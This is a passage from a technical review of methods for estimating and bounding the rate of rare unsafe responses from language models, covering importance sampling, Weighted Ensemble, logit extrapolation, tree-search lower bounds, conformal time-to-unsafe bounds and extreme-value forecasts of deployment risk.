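In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests from StrongREJECT, in five runs of 1,024 samples each. They compared the estimates with rates from 10,000 direct samples.

| Category | Direct estimate | Weighted Ensemble | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
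| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

Weighted Ensemble was closer in all three categories, but this was not a strong test of importance sampling. For disinformation and for hate and harassment, harmful responses were less common in the proposal's output than in the original model's, although a proposal is meant to make them more common. These rates are also high enough to measure directly. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the story experiment, 1,024 direct samples would have been about as precise as Weighted Ensemble for the two more common categories. For illegal goods, direct sampling would have needed roughly five times as many samples to match Weighted Ensemble, although five runs are too few to measure this well.

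Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage over importance sampling when the definition of unsafe changes after the test. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of toxic stories at one score threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. As the reference probability rose from 44 to 289 per million, importance sampling's error grew from 3% to 58%. The three Weighted Ensemble versions that combined internal representations with scores were within 3% of the reference at the lowest threshold. Their text came from the original model, so it only had to be relabelled for the new threshold. Importance sampling uses a proposal tuned to one kind of unsafe output, which may rarely produce another. With Angell and colleagues' mixing, the reused estimate would still be correct on average, but it could be very imprecise.

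### Estimating through a series of intermediate models

An evaluator can also sample from a series of distributions between that of a model that rarely fails and that of one that often does. Neighbouring distributions overlap more than the two ends do, so correcting from one to the next involves less extreme weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method defines distributions with different degrees of bias towards the rare event and samples from them with transition path sampling, which repeatedly alters an existing sequence and accepts or rejects the change. Another statistical method then combines all the samples into an estimate for the original model. Angell and colleagues note that the experiments concentrated on the readability of text from a model trained on TinyStories,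 so they offer no direct evidence about harmful responses from aligned models.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use intermediate models without any weights. They call their 2026 method Logit Path Extrapolation. They take the model under test and a variant that rarely refuses, and blend the two models' logits at every token:

blended logit = b × original logit + (1 − b) × variant logit

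The blend is the original model at b = 1 and the variant at b = 0. Pernice and Aranguri start at b = 0.95 and move towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. They then move back towards the original, drawing up to 100 responses at each step, and stop when none comply. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extend it to b = 1.

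For example, if compliance is 10% at b = 0.6 and 1% at b = 0.7, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, and the line predicts one in 100,000 at b = 1. But if the 1% rate was measured from 100 responses, only one of them complied. If two had complied, the line through the two points would predict about 16 in 100,000. Fits with more points are steadier, but small errors near the variant still grow as the line is extended to the original.

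The straight line is an empirical regularity. If a single choice between two tokens decided whether the model complied, the blending formula would make the logarithm of the odds exactly linear in b. The logarithm of the probability would then be approximately linear when the probability is small, because the odds and the probability are nearly equal there. A real reply depends on many choices, so the line may bend in the range where nobody has observed any failures. Stopping at the first step with no compliance may also push the estimates up, because a step with a very low true rate enters the fit only if it happens to produce a failure.

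Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with the 200 standard harmful requests of HarmBench, a safety benchmark. They kept the requests that drew no compliance in 100 responses and split them by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 responses. They then scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request that eventually drew compliance than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half.

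Logit Path Extrapolation ranked the requests as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses. This does not show that the individual probabilities were accurate, because multiplying every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. The comparison also puts direct sampling at a disadvantage, because with few responses, most requests get an estimate of zero and tie. Pernice and Aranguri plot some predictions alongside rates from 100,000 responses, but they give no overall figure for the error.

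Their method also ranked requests better than importance sampling did. But their version of importance sampling drew whole responses from the variant, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights under control, so the result doesn't show which method is better when each is at its best.

### Rare single tokens and how to score the estimates

Some of this work began with a simpler problem, which Wu and Hilton studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their models used greedy decoding, so the randomness came from the input, whose tokens were drawn independently from a specified distribution, such as jumbled English words or fragments of code. The task was to estimate how often the model would output a given token next. This is a probability over inputs,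 whereas p(x) is a probability over responses to one prompt.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested methods on three models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions. For each distribution, it selected 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. Some used importance sampling, favouring inputs likely to produce the target. Others fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and calculated how often it would lead to the target, without needing to find an input that produces it.

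Importance sampling gave the best results overall. However, ARC points out that an input search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, finding an input that gives a particular output of a cryptographic hash function is practically impossible, but treating the function's outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability. ARC hopes that methods based on internal activations will eventually handle such cases in language models. The best such method it tested, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each observed activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This gives n² combinations from n inputs, but the method assumes that the two parts are independent.

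Comparing such methods requires a rule for scoring their errors. Squared error is unsuitable, because an estimate of zero for a probability of one in a million looks almost perfect. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. With p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. An evaluator measuring an unknown probability could not make this adjustment.

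Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generalise the loss to

∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from p to p̂

A small positive ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. With ε at zero and α at 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α at 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive the same penalty. The loss is proper, which means that a method minimizes its expected loss by reporting its best estimate. Parulekar and Liu also weight the losses so that a tenfold error counts about equally for probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

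The choice of α changed which method performed best on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Parulekar and Liu's method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a probability of one in a million could be the product of six probabilities of one in ten. They apply the method to internal activations, using a fitted distribution that may not match the real one. With α at 1.5, their method beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α at 2, quadratic logit decomposition performed best because it tends to overestimate. The importance-sampling methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens.

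The same difficulty affects comparisons for aligned models. Angell and colleagues measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates, which is undefined if either is zero. They excluded requests with a direct estimate of zero and raised any estimate below one in a million to that value. An importance-sampling estimate of zero therefore produces the same error as an estimate of one in a million, although the difference could matter a great deal in deployment.

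### Guaranteed lower bounds

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for unsafe responses and add up their exact probabilities. All possible responses form a tree that branches at each token, and the model supplies the probability of every branch. The search repeatedly extends the partial response that looks most promising based on its probability and the model's internal representation of it. When the judge labels a partial response harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and stops exploring that branch.

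Suppose the search finds an opening with a probability of 0.001, followed by harmful text with a probability of 0.02. Their product, 0.00002, is a lower bound on p(x), because other branches can only add to it. A poor search may give a bound far below p(x), but the bound is still valid and has no sampling error.

The guarantee assumes that a harmful partial response remains harmful whatever follows. This is true if the judge only looks for forbidden words. It may be false if the judge evaluates complete responses, since it could label a response safe because it ends with a retraction. Nazeri and colleagues used lists of forbidden words in most of their experiments, where a refusal that mentions one of the words would also count as harmful.

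With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the probability of an unsafe output was about 4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.2-3B on a request related to explosives, at temperature 1 and top-k 10. Direct sampling with the same budget produced no unsafe outputs and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2%. For Phi-4 on a similar request, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true probabilities could be far higher than either lower bound.

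For a question about robbing a bank, the lower bound on the probability of an unsafe response from Llama-3.2-3B was 1.3 in a million at temperature 0.4 and about 70 times lower at temperature 1. The bound may have fallen because the model's probability is spread over more responses at temperature 1, so a short search covers less of it. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the model is safer at that temperature. A lower bound can show that a model misses a safety target, but not that it meets one.

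### Access, bias and the meaning of zero

The methods differ in what they require and in how far anyone has checked them at low probabilities.

| Method | Access needed | Bias | Meaning of a zero result | Tests at very low probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Responses only | None | p(x) is probably below 3/n | Serves as the reference for the other methods |
| Importance sampling with a less safe variant | Model weights | None if the proposal covers all unsafe responses, though most runs may be too low | The proposal sample contained no unsafe response that counted | Only prompts with a failure in 10,000 direct samples |
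| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue partial replies, and internal representations for the best results | None | No final reply was unsafe | About one in 80,000 on a tiny model, 0.25% and above in the main results for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of the model and of a less safe variant | Unknown, depends on the straight line | Does not occur, as the default estimate is one in a million | Ranking of prompts against 100,000 direct samples |
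| Activation methods for single tokens | Internal activations | Depends on the fitted distribution | Rare for these methods | One in a billion to one in 100,000, on models with up to four layers |
| Tree search | Token probabilities and internal representations | Always at or below p(x) if harmful text stays harmful | No information | Bounds below one in a million, without true values for comparison |

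A sample with no unsafe responses gives a useful upper bound only under direct sampling. If none of n responses from a proposal is unsafe, the rule of three limits the proposal's unsafe rate to 3/n. To bound p(x), the evaluator must multiply this limit by the largest weight an unsafe response could have. The weights average 1 over all the proposal's responses, so the largest weight is at least 1. Unless the evaluator can prove that every unsafe response has a weight below 1, the bound is no better than the one from n safe responses sampled from the original model.

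## Predicting how many responses a prompt allows before an unsafe one

An evaluator can also estimate when the first unsafe response to a prompt is likely to come, rather than how likely each response is to be unsafe. Davidov and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) predict this from the wording of the prompt. For each new prompt, they seek a lower predictive bound on T, the position of the first unsafe response. T should be at or above this bound with a chosen probability, such as 90%. After the initial training and calibration, computing a new bound requires running a predictor once, without sampling any responses.

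If the evaluator knew p(x) and the responses were independent, there would be nothing to predict. T is at least L when the first L − 1 responses are all safe, so a 90% bound must satisfy

(1 − p)ᴸ⁻¹ ≥ 0.9, which gives L − 1 ≤ ln 0.9 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.105/p

When p is one in 1,000, the highest valid bound is 106. That bound is far below the mean wait of 1,000 responses because it has to hold in nine runs out of ten. When p is one in a million, the highest valid bound is about 105,000.

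Checking such a bound takes far fewer responses than measuring p. By the rule of three, supporting a claim that p is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean responses to the prompt, while checking whether the prompt reaches its bound of 106 takes 105 responses. A single check provides little information about a prompt, but the results for thousands of prompts show how often the bounds hold, even if nobody knows p for any of them.

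### Prompts as patients

Davidov and colleagues treat each prompt as a patient in a medical study, the first unsafe response as the event, and the sampling limit as the end of follow-up. A prompt that reaches the limit without an unsafe response is censored, like a patient who leaves the study before the event.

Survival analysis offers many models that predict waiting times from a patient's characteristics, but they don't guarantee their predictions. A neural network trained on prompts could give bounds ten times too high, and nothing in its output would reveal the error. Conformal prediction methods correct this. The evaluator measures how often the predictions fail on examples the network has not seen, then raises or lowers the bounds until the failure rate is right. This works with any predictor, although a poor one leads to less useful bounds.

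Other statisticians had already combined conformal prediction with survival analysis. Davidov and colleagues build on one of these methods, Adaptive-T, which must estimate each patient's probability of remaining in the study long enough. An evaluator of language models decides how long to keep sampling responses to each prompt, so the evaluator knows the corresponding probabilities exactly.

### Calibrating the predictor

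The predictor works with quantiles of T. The 10% quantile for a prompt is the response by which 10% of runs would have failed, which is also its 90% lower bound. In the experiments, the network predicts p(x), and the geometric distribution converts this into a quantile at any level τ:

q_τ(x) = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p(x)), rounded up

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the prompts at random into a training set and a calibration set.
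2. Sample responses to the training prompts and train the predictor on the labels.
3. Set a sampling limit for each calibration prompt before sampling it. Then draw responses until one is unsafe or the limit is reached.
4. For each level τ, estimate the miscoverage, which is the share of prompts that fail before their predicted τ quantile.
5. Find the largest τ at which the estimated miscoverage, there and at every lower level, is at most 10%. The bound for a new prompt is its predicted quantile at this level.

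If the predictor predicted the true quantiles for every prompt, step 5 would select a level close to 10%. If it tends to overestimate waits, the selected level will be lower.

Some calibration prompts have limits too low to show whether they would reach the quantile, so the estimate in step 4 uses only those with high enough limits. It weights each of these by the inverse of its chance of having such a limit. With n calibration prompts,

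estimated miscoverage at τ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × [limit of prompt i is at least its τ quantile] × [Tᵢ is below that quantile]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and 1/wᵢ is the probability that the first bracket is 1. On average, wᵢ cancels this probability and leaves the chance that the prompt fails before its quantile, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the predictor gives six of ten calibration prompts the same high risk and the other four the same lower risk. The evaluator uses each prompt's predicted 40% quantile as its sampling limit, but has only enough budget to sample each lower-risk prompt with probability one half.

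| | Six higher-risk prompts | Four lower-risk prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted 10% quantile | 21 | 83 |
| Predicted 20% quantile | 44 | 175 |
| Predicted 30% quantile | 70 | 280 |
| Predicted 40% quantile, the sampling limit | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of being sampled | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight if sampled | 1 | 2 |

Among the six higher-risk prompts, one first fails at response 30, another at response 60, and the other four give 100 safe responses. Of two randomly selected lower-risk prompts, one first fails at response 250 and the other gives 400 safe responses.

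At the 10% level, no prompt fails before its quantile, so the estimated miscoverage is zero. At the 20% level, the failure at response 30 comes before the quantile of 44, so the estimate is 1/10, or 10%. At the 30% level, all three failures count. The failure at response 250 has a weight of 2 because it also represents the lower-risk prompts that the evaluator didn't sample, so the estimate is (1 + 1 + 2)/10, or 40%.

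Of the four levels in the table, the evaluator would choose 20%. The full method also tries levels in between and would stop at about 26%, just before the failure at response 60 starts to count. A new prompt would then get a bound of 60 if the predictor gave it the higher risk and 240 if the lower. With only ten prompts, one more early failure could have changed these bounds completely, so a real calibration set needs thousands of prompts.

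### Dividing the sampling budget

Davidov and colleagues first consider a naive scheme that draws each prompt's limit at random from a geometric distribution, regardless of the prompt. This wastes many responses. If a prompt has a predicted quantile of 1,000 but a limit of 600, the evaluator may draw 600 safe responses and still not know whether the prompt would have reached 1,000 without an unsafe one. High limits are also rare. With an average limit of 100, only about one prompt in 23,000 would have a limit of at least 1,000, so a single failure among such prompts would have a weight of about 23,000.

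Their improved schemes sample a prompt either up to a predicted quantile or not at all. The quantile's level must be higher than the one the evaluator expects to choose in step 5, because the search cannot go beyond it. They suggest 20% as a reasonable level for a fairly accurate predictor and a 90% target, but their experiments use about 56%. With accurate predictions, the 56% level means sampling up to about 0.83/p responses, nearly eight times the 90% bound. The extra responses leave room to correct a predictor that is far too cautious. If the level is too low, the bounds will be lower than necessary but still valid.

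The basic version gives every prompt the same expected number of responses. If the average budget is 100 responses per prompt, a prompt with a limit of 1,000 has a 10% chance of being sampled and a weight of 10. But a prompt with a limit of one million would have a weight of 10,000. The trimmed version therefore replaces any predicted quantile above a cap M with M. For a total calibration budget B, no weight can then exceed

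γ = nM/B, or 1 if this is smaller

The optimised version keeps the cap and chooses the sampling probabilities πᵢ that minimise the average weight. If fᵢ is the limit of prompt i, the problem is to minimise

(1/n) Σ 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢ πᵢ ≤ B and πᵢ ≤ 1

The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. Adding a multiplier λ for the budget and setting the derivative for πᵢ to zero gives −1/(nπᵢ²) + λfᵢ = 0, and therefore

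πᵢ = 1/√(nλfᵢ), or 1 if this is larger

A numerical search then finds the λ that uses up the budget. A prompt with four times the sampling limit of another has half the chance of being sampled, unless either probability is capped at 1.

The ten invented prompts illustrate this rule with a budget of 1,400 responses. The trimmed version would allow 140 expected responses per prompt, but the six higher-risk prompts need only 100 each, so 240 responses would go unused. It would sample each lower-risk prompt with a probability of 0.35 and give it a weight of 2.9. The optimised version uses the spare responses on the lower-risk prompts, which raises their probability to 0.5 and lowers their weight to 2.

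In every version, a prompt's limit must not depend on the responses it produces. Suppose 100 prompts have a predicted quantile of 100, and ten of them would produce their first unsafe response between responses 21 and 100. If the evaluator samples each prompt with probability 1/2, about five of the ten failures will appear, and giving each a weight of 2 brings the count to about ten. Suppose instead that the evaluator draws 20 responses to every prompt and continues only with the 50 prompts whose responses came closest to being unsafe. If those include nine of the ten failing prompts, the weighted count will be 18 and the bounds will be too low. Continuing with the other 50 would give a count of two and bounds that are too high. Medical studies have the same problem when patients drop out because they are getting worse. The evaluator can still stop at a prompt's first unsafe response, because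 T is then known.

### The guarantee and its slack

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the data,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n]

The target miscoverage is α, such as 10%. The probability δ allows for an unlucky calibration set, and coverage is measured over new prompts and the random responses to them. The theorem holds for any language model, judge, prompt distribution and sampling budget, no matter how inaccurate the predictor is. But the coverage it guarantees is below the target by the square-root term, called the slack.

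As an illustration, take 19,888 calibration prompts, a cap of 1,000, an average budget of 100 responses per prompt and δ = 0.1. Then γ is 10 and the slack is

√(205 × 2.303 / 19,888) ≈ 0.154

With these settings, an evaluator who aims for 90% coverage would have a formal guarantee of only about 75%. The paper's test on real prompts used a different γ of 2. With the same number of prompts and the same δ, that gives a slack of 3.9 percentage points and a guarantee of about 86%. At this γ, an average budget of 100 allows a cap of only 200, and reducing the slack to one point would take about 300,000 calibration prompts.

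The formula is more pessimistic than it needs to be. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. A more direct use of the same inequality gives a slack of √[(γ² + 1) × ln(1/δ) / 2n], or 7.6 points in the illustration. (The published proof loses a square root at one step, but the direct argument shows that the theorem is still true.)

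The usual error is smaller again. If every prompt has the same miscoverage m and the average weight is w̄, Davidov and colleagues show that the estimated miscoverage has a variance of

(m × w̄ − m²) / n

With m at 10%, an average weight of 10 and 19,888 prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. An evaluator can therefore expect coverage close to 90% in this example, even though the theorem guarantees only 75%.

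Raising the target coverage doesn't reduce the slack. With a 99.9% target and the settings from the test on real prompts, the theorem would guarantee only 96% coverage, so up to 4% of prompts could fail before their bounds. That guarantee is too weak for an operator who wants no more than one early failure in 1,000 prompts.

### Tests on synthetic and real prompts

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 synthetic prompts, each consisting of ten numbers related to a known unsafe probability. This probability was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 for 90% of the prompts, and between one in a million and one in 100,000 for the rest. They trained on 45,000 prompts with 500 simulated responses each, calibrated on another 45,000 and tested on the remaining 10,000. They set γ to 10, which makes the slack about 10 points at δ = 0.1, and repeated the random sampling 20 times.

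In the second test, Llama 3.2 1B completed half-sentences from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Detoxify judged the responses. Of the 99,442 prompts, 50% were for training, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The training set alone required about 25 million responses (500 per prompt), which do not count towards the calibration budget. The predictor was ModernBERT, a small text-analysis model trained to predict the share of unsafe responses from the prompt. With an average budget of 100, the optimised calibration took about 23 minutes on six GPUs.

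The table summarises coverage and mean bounds, which Davidov and colleagues plotted. The target coverage was 90% in both tests. A higher bound is more useful if coverage is on target.

| Method | Synthetic prompts | *RealToxicityPrompts* |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor without calibration | Coverage below target | Coverage above target, with needlessly low bounds |
| Naive | Coverage far below target at low budgets and above it at high ones | Coverage below target and variable at low budgets |
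| Basic | Coverage near target except at low budgets, but variable, with higher bounds than the trimmed and optimised versions | Not tested |
| Trimmed | Coverage near target, with bounds that rise with the budget | Not tested |
| Optimised | Coverage at target with the least variation, and bounds that rise with the budget | Coverage near target with little variation, and bounds that eventually exceed those of the uncalibrated predictor |

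The uncalibrated predictor was overconfident in one test and too cautious in the other, so a fixed safety margin could not have corrected it. Calibration brought coverage close to 90% in both tests. On the real prompts, the naive method's mean bound matched the optimised version's at high budgets, so the optimised version's main advantage was its reliability at low budgets.

In the synthetic test, Davidov and colleagues could also calculate the ideal bounds from the known probabilities. They report that the optimised bounds became similar in size to the ideal ones as the budget grew. However, about 92% of the mean ideal bound comes from the safest tenth of the prompts, whose ideal bounds range from about 10,500 to 105,000. At an average budget of 1,200, the optimised bounds are capped at 12,000, so for most of these prompts they must be well below the ideal.

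In a separate comparison at an average budget of 1,000, raising the cap γ raised the bounds but made coverage vary more between runs. Coverage varied about as much for the optimised version with γ at 100 as for the trimmed version with γ at 10, and the optimised version's bounds were much higher.

The real-data test used five runs on a single split of the prompts. To check coverage, Davidov and colleagues sampled responses to each test prompt up to its bound, with a limit of 2,400 responses. This limit was high enough for every optimised bound, but for the other two methods they could determine only a range for the coverage.

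The test also provides little evidence about aligned models, because it seems to have used the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has had no alignment training. The paper cites Meta's page for that version and does not mention the instruction-tuned one, and completing half a sentence is a natural task for a base model. The results show that the calibration works when unsafe completions are fairly common. They leave open whether the predictor could recognise the risky prompts of a model that fails once in 100,000 responses, because 500 responses to each training prompt would contain almost no failures to learn from.

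### Coverage on average and coverage where it matters

The guarantee holds on average across prompts. If T reaches its bound for 98% of prompts in 90% of the traffic and for 18% in the remaining 10%, overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%. Assuming p is the same for all prompts within a group, the bounds in the larger group are about five times lower than 90% coverage allows, and those in the smaller group are about 16 times too high. This matters most if the smaller group contains the riskiest prompts, because an evaluator most needs reliable bounds for those.

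Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% coverage may not hold among prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. This matters for routing, where a service applies lighter checks to prompts with high bounds. Risky prompts wrongly predicted to be safe get high bounds, so these errors would be concentrated among the prompts with the lightest checks.

The cap can cause such a gap even if the predictor is perfect. Suppose 80% of prompts have a p of one in a million, 20% have a p of one in 1,000, and the cap is 1,000. The safe prompts all get a bound of 1,000 and miss it only 0.1% of the time. Calibration looks for the highest level that keeps the average miscoverage at 10%, so the risky prompts can miss their bounds almost half the time:

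0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 49.6% = 10%

The method gives the risky prompts a bound of about 685, although the correct 90% bound for each of them is 106. This happens because the safe prompts account for almost none of the permitted errors, so the method allows the rest to fall on the risky prompts.

When failures are rare enough, an evaluator can meet the average coverage guarantee without predicting which prompts are risky. Suppose 95% of a service's prompts never produce an unsafe response and the other 5% always do. Assigning a bound of 2,400 responses to every prompt would achieve 95% coverage, above a 90% target, but the bound would be wrong for every risky prompt. Good average coverage for an aligned model may therefore reflect only the large share of safe prompts.

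An evaluator who knows in advance which group matters, such as medical questions, can calibrate on that group separately. The guarantee then applies to the average within the group, but it is looser because the calibration set is smaller. Cutting the calibration set in the real-data test to a tenth of its size, or 1,989 prompts, raises the slack from 3.9 to 12.3 points when γ is 2. Selecting prompts by their predicted bounds is a harder case, which Davidov and colleagues leave to future work.

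The cap also limits how well the bounds can distinguish small risks. With γ at 2 and an average budget of 1,200 responses per prompt, no bound can exceed 2,400, which is the 90% bound for a p of about one in 23,000. Prompts with a p of one in 100,000 and one in a billion would both get 2,400. A p of one in a million would justify a bound of about 105,000, but allowing bounds that large would take an average budget of about 53,000 responses per prompt, or as many as a billion responses across 19,888 calibration prompts. Although the method shares the sampling budget across prompts, the number of responses it samples per prompt must still be about as large as the bounds it gives.

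The calibration prompts must also come from the same distribution as the future ones. Bounds calibrated last month may be too high if the service has since attracted new users or a news event has led people to ask new questions. The guarantee applies even less to jailbreaks, because attackers choose their prompts based on how the model responds. The model, its settings and the judge must stay the same too.

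A judge's false alarms also affect the bounds, because the evaluator observes the first flagged response, which may be safe. If the judge wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000, the correct 90% lower bound for the first flag is only response 106, even for a prompt that never produces an unsafe response.

### Conversations and changing traffic

Survival models are more useful for conversations, where the chance of failure can change with each turn, because they are designed for risks that vary over time. *Time-To-Inconsistency* applies several of them to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine language models. These include the Cox model, which estimates how each characteristic multiplies the risk at any moment, and random survival forests, which combine many decision trees. The event they predict is a loss of consistency under adversarial pressure, so the results are not rates of unsafe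 output.

Shai Feldman and Yaniv Romano, two of the researchers behind the time-to-unsafe method, also study attacks that take several conversation turns in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026). Such attacks are closer to how attackers behave than sending the same prompt repeatedly. Their method divides the evaluation budget dynamically.

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, address changing traffic. Their method, PROBE, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent will need to succeed at a task. Tasks arrive one at a time, and PROBE adjusts its bounds after each one instead of relying on a fixed calibration set.

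PROBE extends a simple rule for online calibration. The evaluator starts with a permitted miss rate of 10% and raises it slightly whenever a bound holds, which makes the next bound less cautious. Whenever a bound fails, the evaluator lowers the rate by nine times as much. The adjustments balance when one bound in ten fails, so the rule can adapt to a change in the tasks without anyone identifying the cause.

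The rule depends on whether each bound held, but running every agent long enough to find out would take a lot of compute. Lotan and colleagues therefore follow only some tasks up to their bounds, choosing them at random with known probabilities. If they follow half the tasks, each miss they observe counts as two, as in the calibration of prompts.

For the tasks they do not follow, they use a model's estimate, ρ, of the chance of a miss. To prevent errors in ρ from biasing the result, they subtract it again when they do follow a task. Let e be 1 if a bound fails and 0 if it holds. When the chance of following a task is one half, the rule receives ρ if nobody follows it and 2e − ρ if somebody does. The average is

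½ × ρ + ½ × (2e − ρ) = e

The correction is therefore right on average even if ρ is badly wrong, while an accurate ρ makes the adjustments less erratic.

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repairs, searches for medical documents and tasks with detailed instructions. On the software and search tasks, the uncalibrated predictor's bounds failed too often. A simpler online method, which used the weights without the correction, gave bounds that were larger than necessary and held more than 90% of the time. PROBE's bounds were tighter and held closer to 90% of the time. As in the earlier work, the formal guarantee is much weaker than the observed performance. After 1,000 tasks with δ at 0.1, the allowance for random error alone is at least 6.9 percentage points, and it grows if the evaluator follows only some of the tasks.

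PROBE's guarantee does not require future tasks to resemble past ones, but it applies only to the average over the tasks that arrive. The bounds could fail often during a run of risky tasks if they held often enough at other times. Lotan and colleagues suggest using the framework for unsafe behaviour and policy violations, but they tested it only on successful completion. A safety version would need lower bounds, because an upper bound on the time to a failure does not rule out an early one. It would also have to learn from very few failures. If an agent breaks a rule once in 100,000 steps and the evaluator can run 25 steps per task, the chance of seeing any violation in 1,000 tasks is only about 22%.

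## Forecasting risk across the prompts of a whole deployment

A lower predictive bound describes a single prompt. An operator also needs to know what will happen over the next million or billion prompts, most of which nobody has tested. To forecast this, the evaluator has to combine many prompts' probabilities of producing an unsafe output and estimate how risky the worst unseen prompts will be.

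### Three measures of deployment risk

Suppose a service answers n future prompts, x₁ to xₙ, once each. Three quantities describe the risk:

expected number of unsafe outputs = p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ))

worst-query risk = the largest of p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)

The second formula assumes the responses are independent. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call its result the aggregate risk.

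The expected number of failures is useful when an operator can tolerate some failures and has to plan for complaints or compare two models. The chance of at least one failure matters when even one is unacceptable, such as a response with working instructions for a weapon. Worst-query risk helps an operator decide whether to search for particular prompts and block them, because a prompt with a high p(x) works repeatedly for anyone who has it.

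The earlier example of concentrated and spread risk shows how the three can differ. In both cases, the service now receives a million different prompts, each exactly once.

| | Ten prompts with p = 0.1, the rest zero | Every prompt with p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 65% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.1 | 0.000001 |

If a deployment's n prompts are independent random draws from traffic with an average unsafe rate of μ, the expected number of unsafe outputs is nμ and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. Neither depends on how the risk varies between prompts, whereas worst-query risk, the highest unsafe probability among the n prompts, depends only on the upper end of that variation. Jones and colleagues forecast it with Q(n), the unsafe probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The actual maximum varies around Q(n) and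 falls below it in about 37% of deployments, because (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is close to 0.37 for large n.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test prompts

A test of 1,000 prompts can give a fair estimate of Q(100) and a rough one of Q(1,000), but Q(100,000) is out of its reach. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate to it. They first convert each test prompt's unsafe probability into a score:

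ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.63 when p is one in a million to −2.22 when p is one in 10,000 and 0.37 when p is one half.

The next step comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. For a Gumbel distribution with centre c and scale s, the share of values above ψ is

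S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − c)/s)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − c)/s) for high ψ

The logarithm of this share is a straight line in ψ, so in the upper tail

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Let ψₙ be the score that corresponds to Q(n). By definition, one prompt in n reaches it, so S(ψₙ) = 1/n and

−ln n = aψₙ + b, which gives ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

The published derivation ends with ln n − b instead of ln n + b. This is presumably a misprint, because forecasts made with that formula would be absurdly high. Reversing the transformation, with −ln p = exp(−ψ), gives

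−ln Q(n) = exp(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This is a power law. Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor below 1.

To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest test scores by least squares. With 1,000 test prompts, these ten run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Suppose the top 1% of prompts begins at p = 0.000001 and the top 0.1% at p = 0.0001. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast lowers it by another third for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

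| Prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) | Expected unsafe outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.00013 | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 0.13 | 12% |
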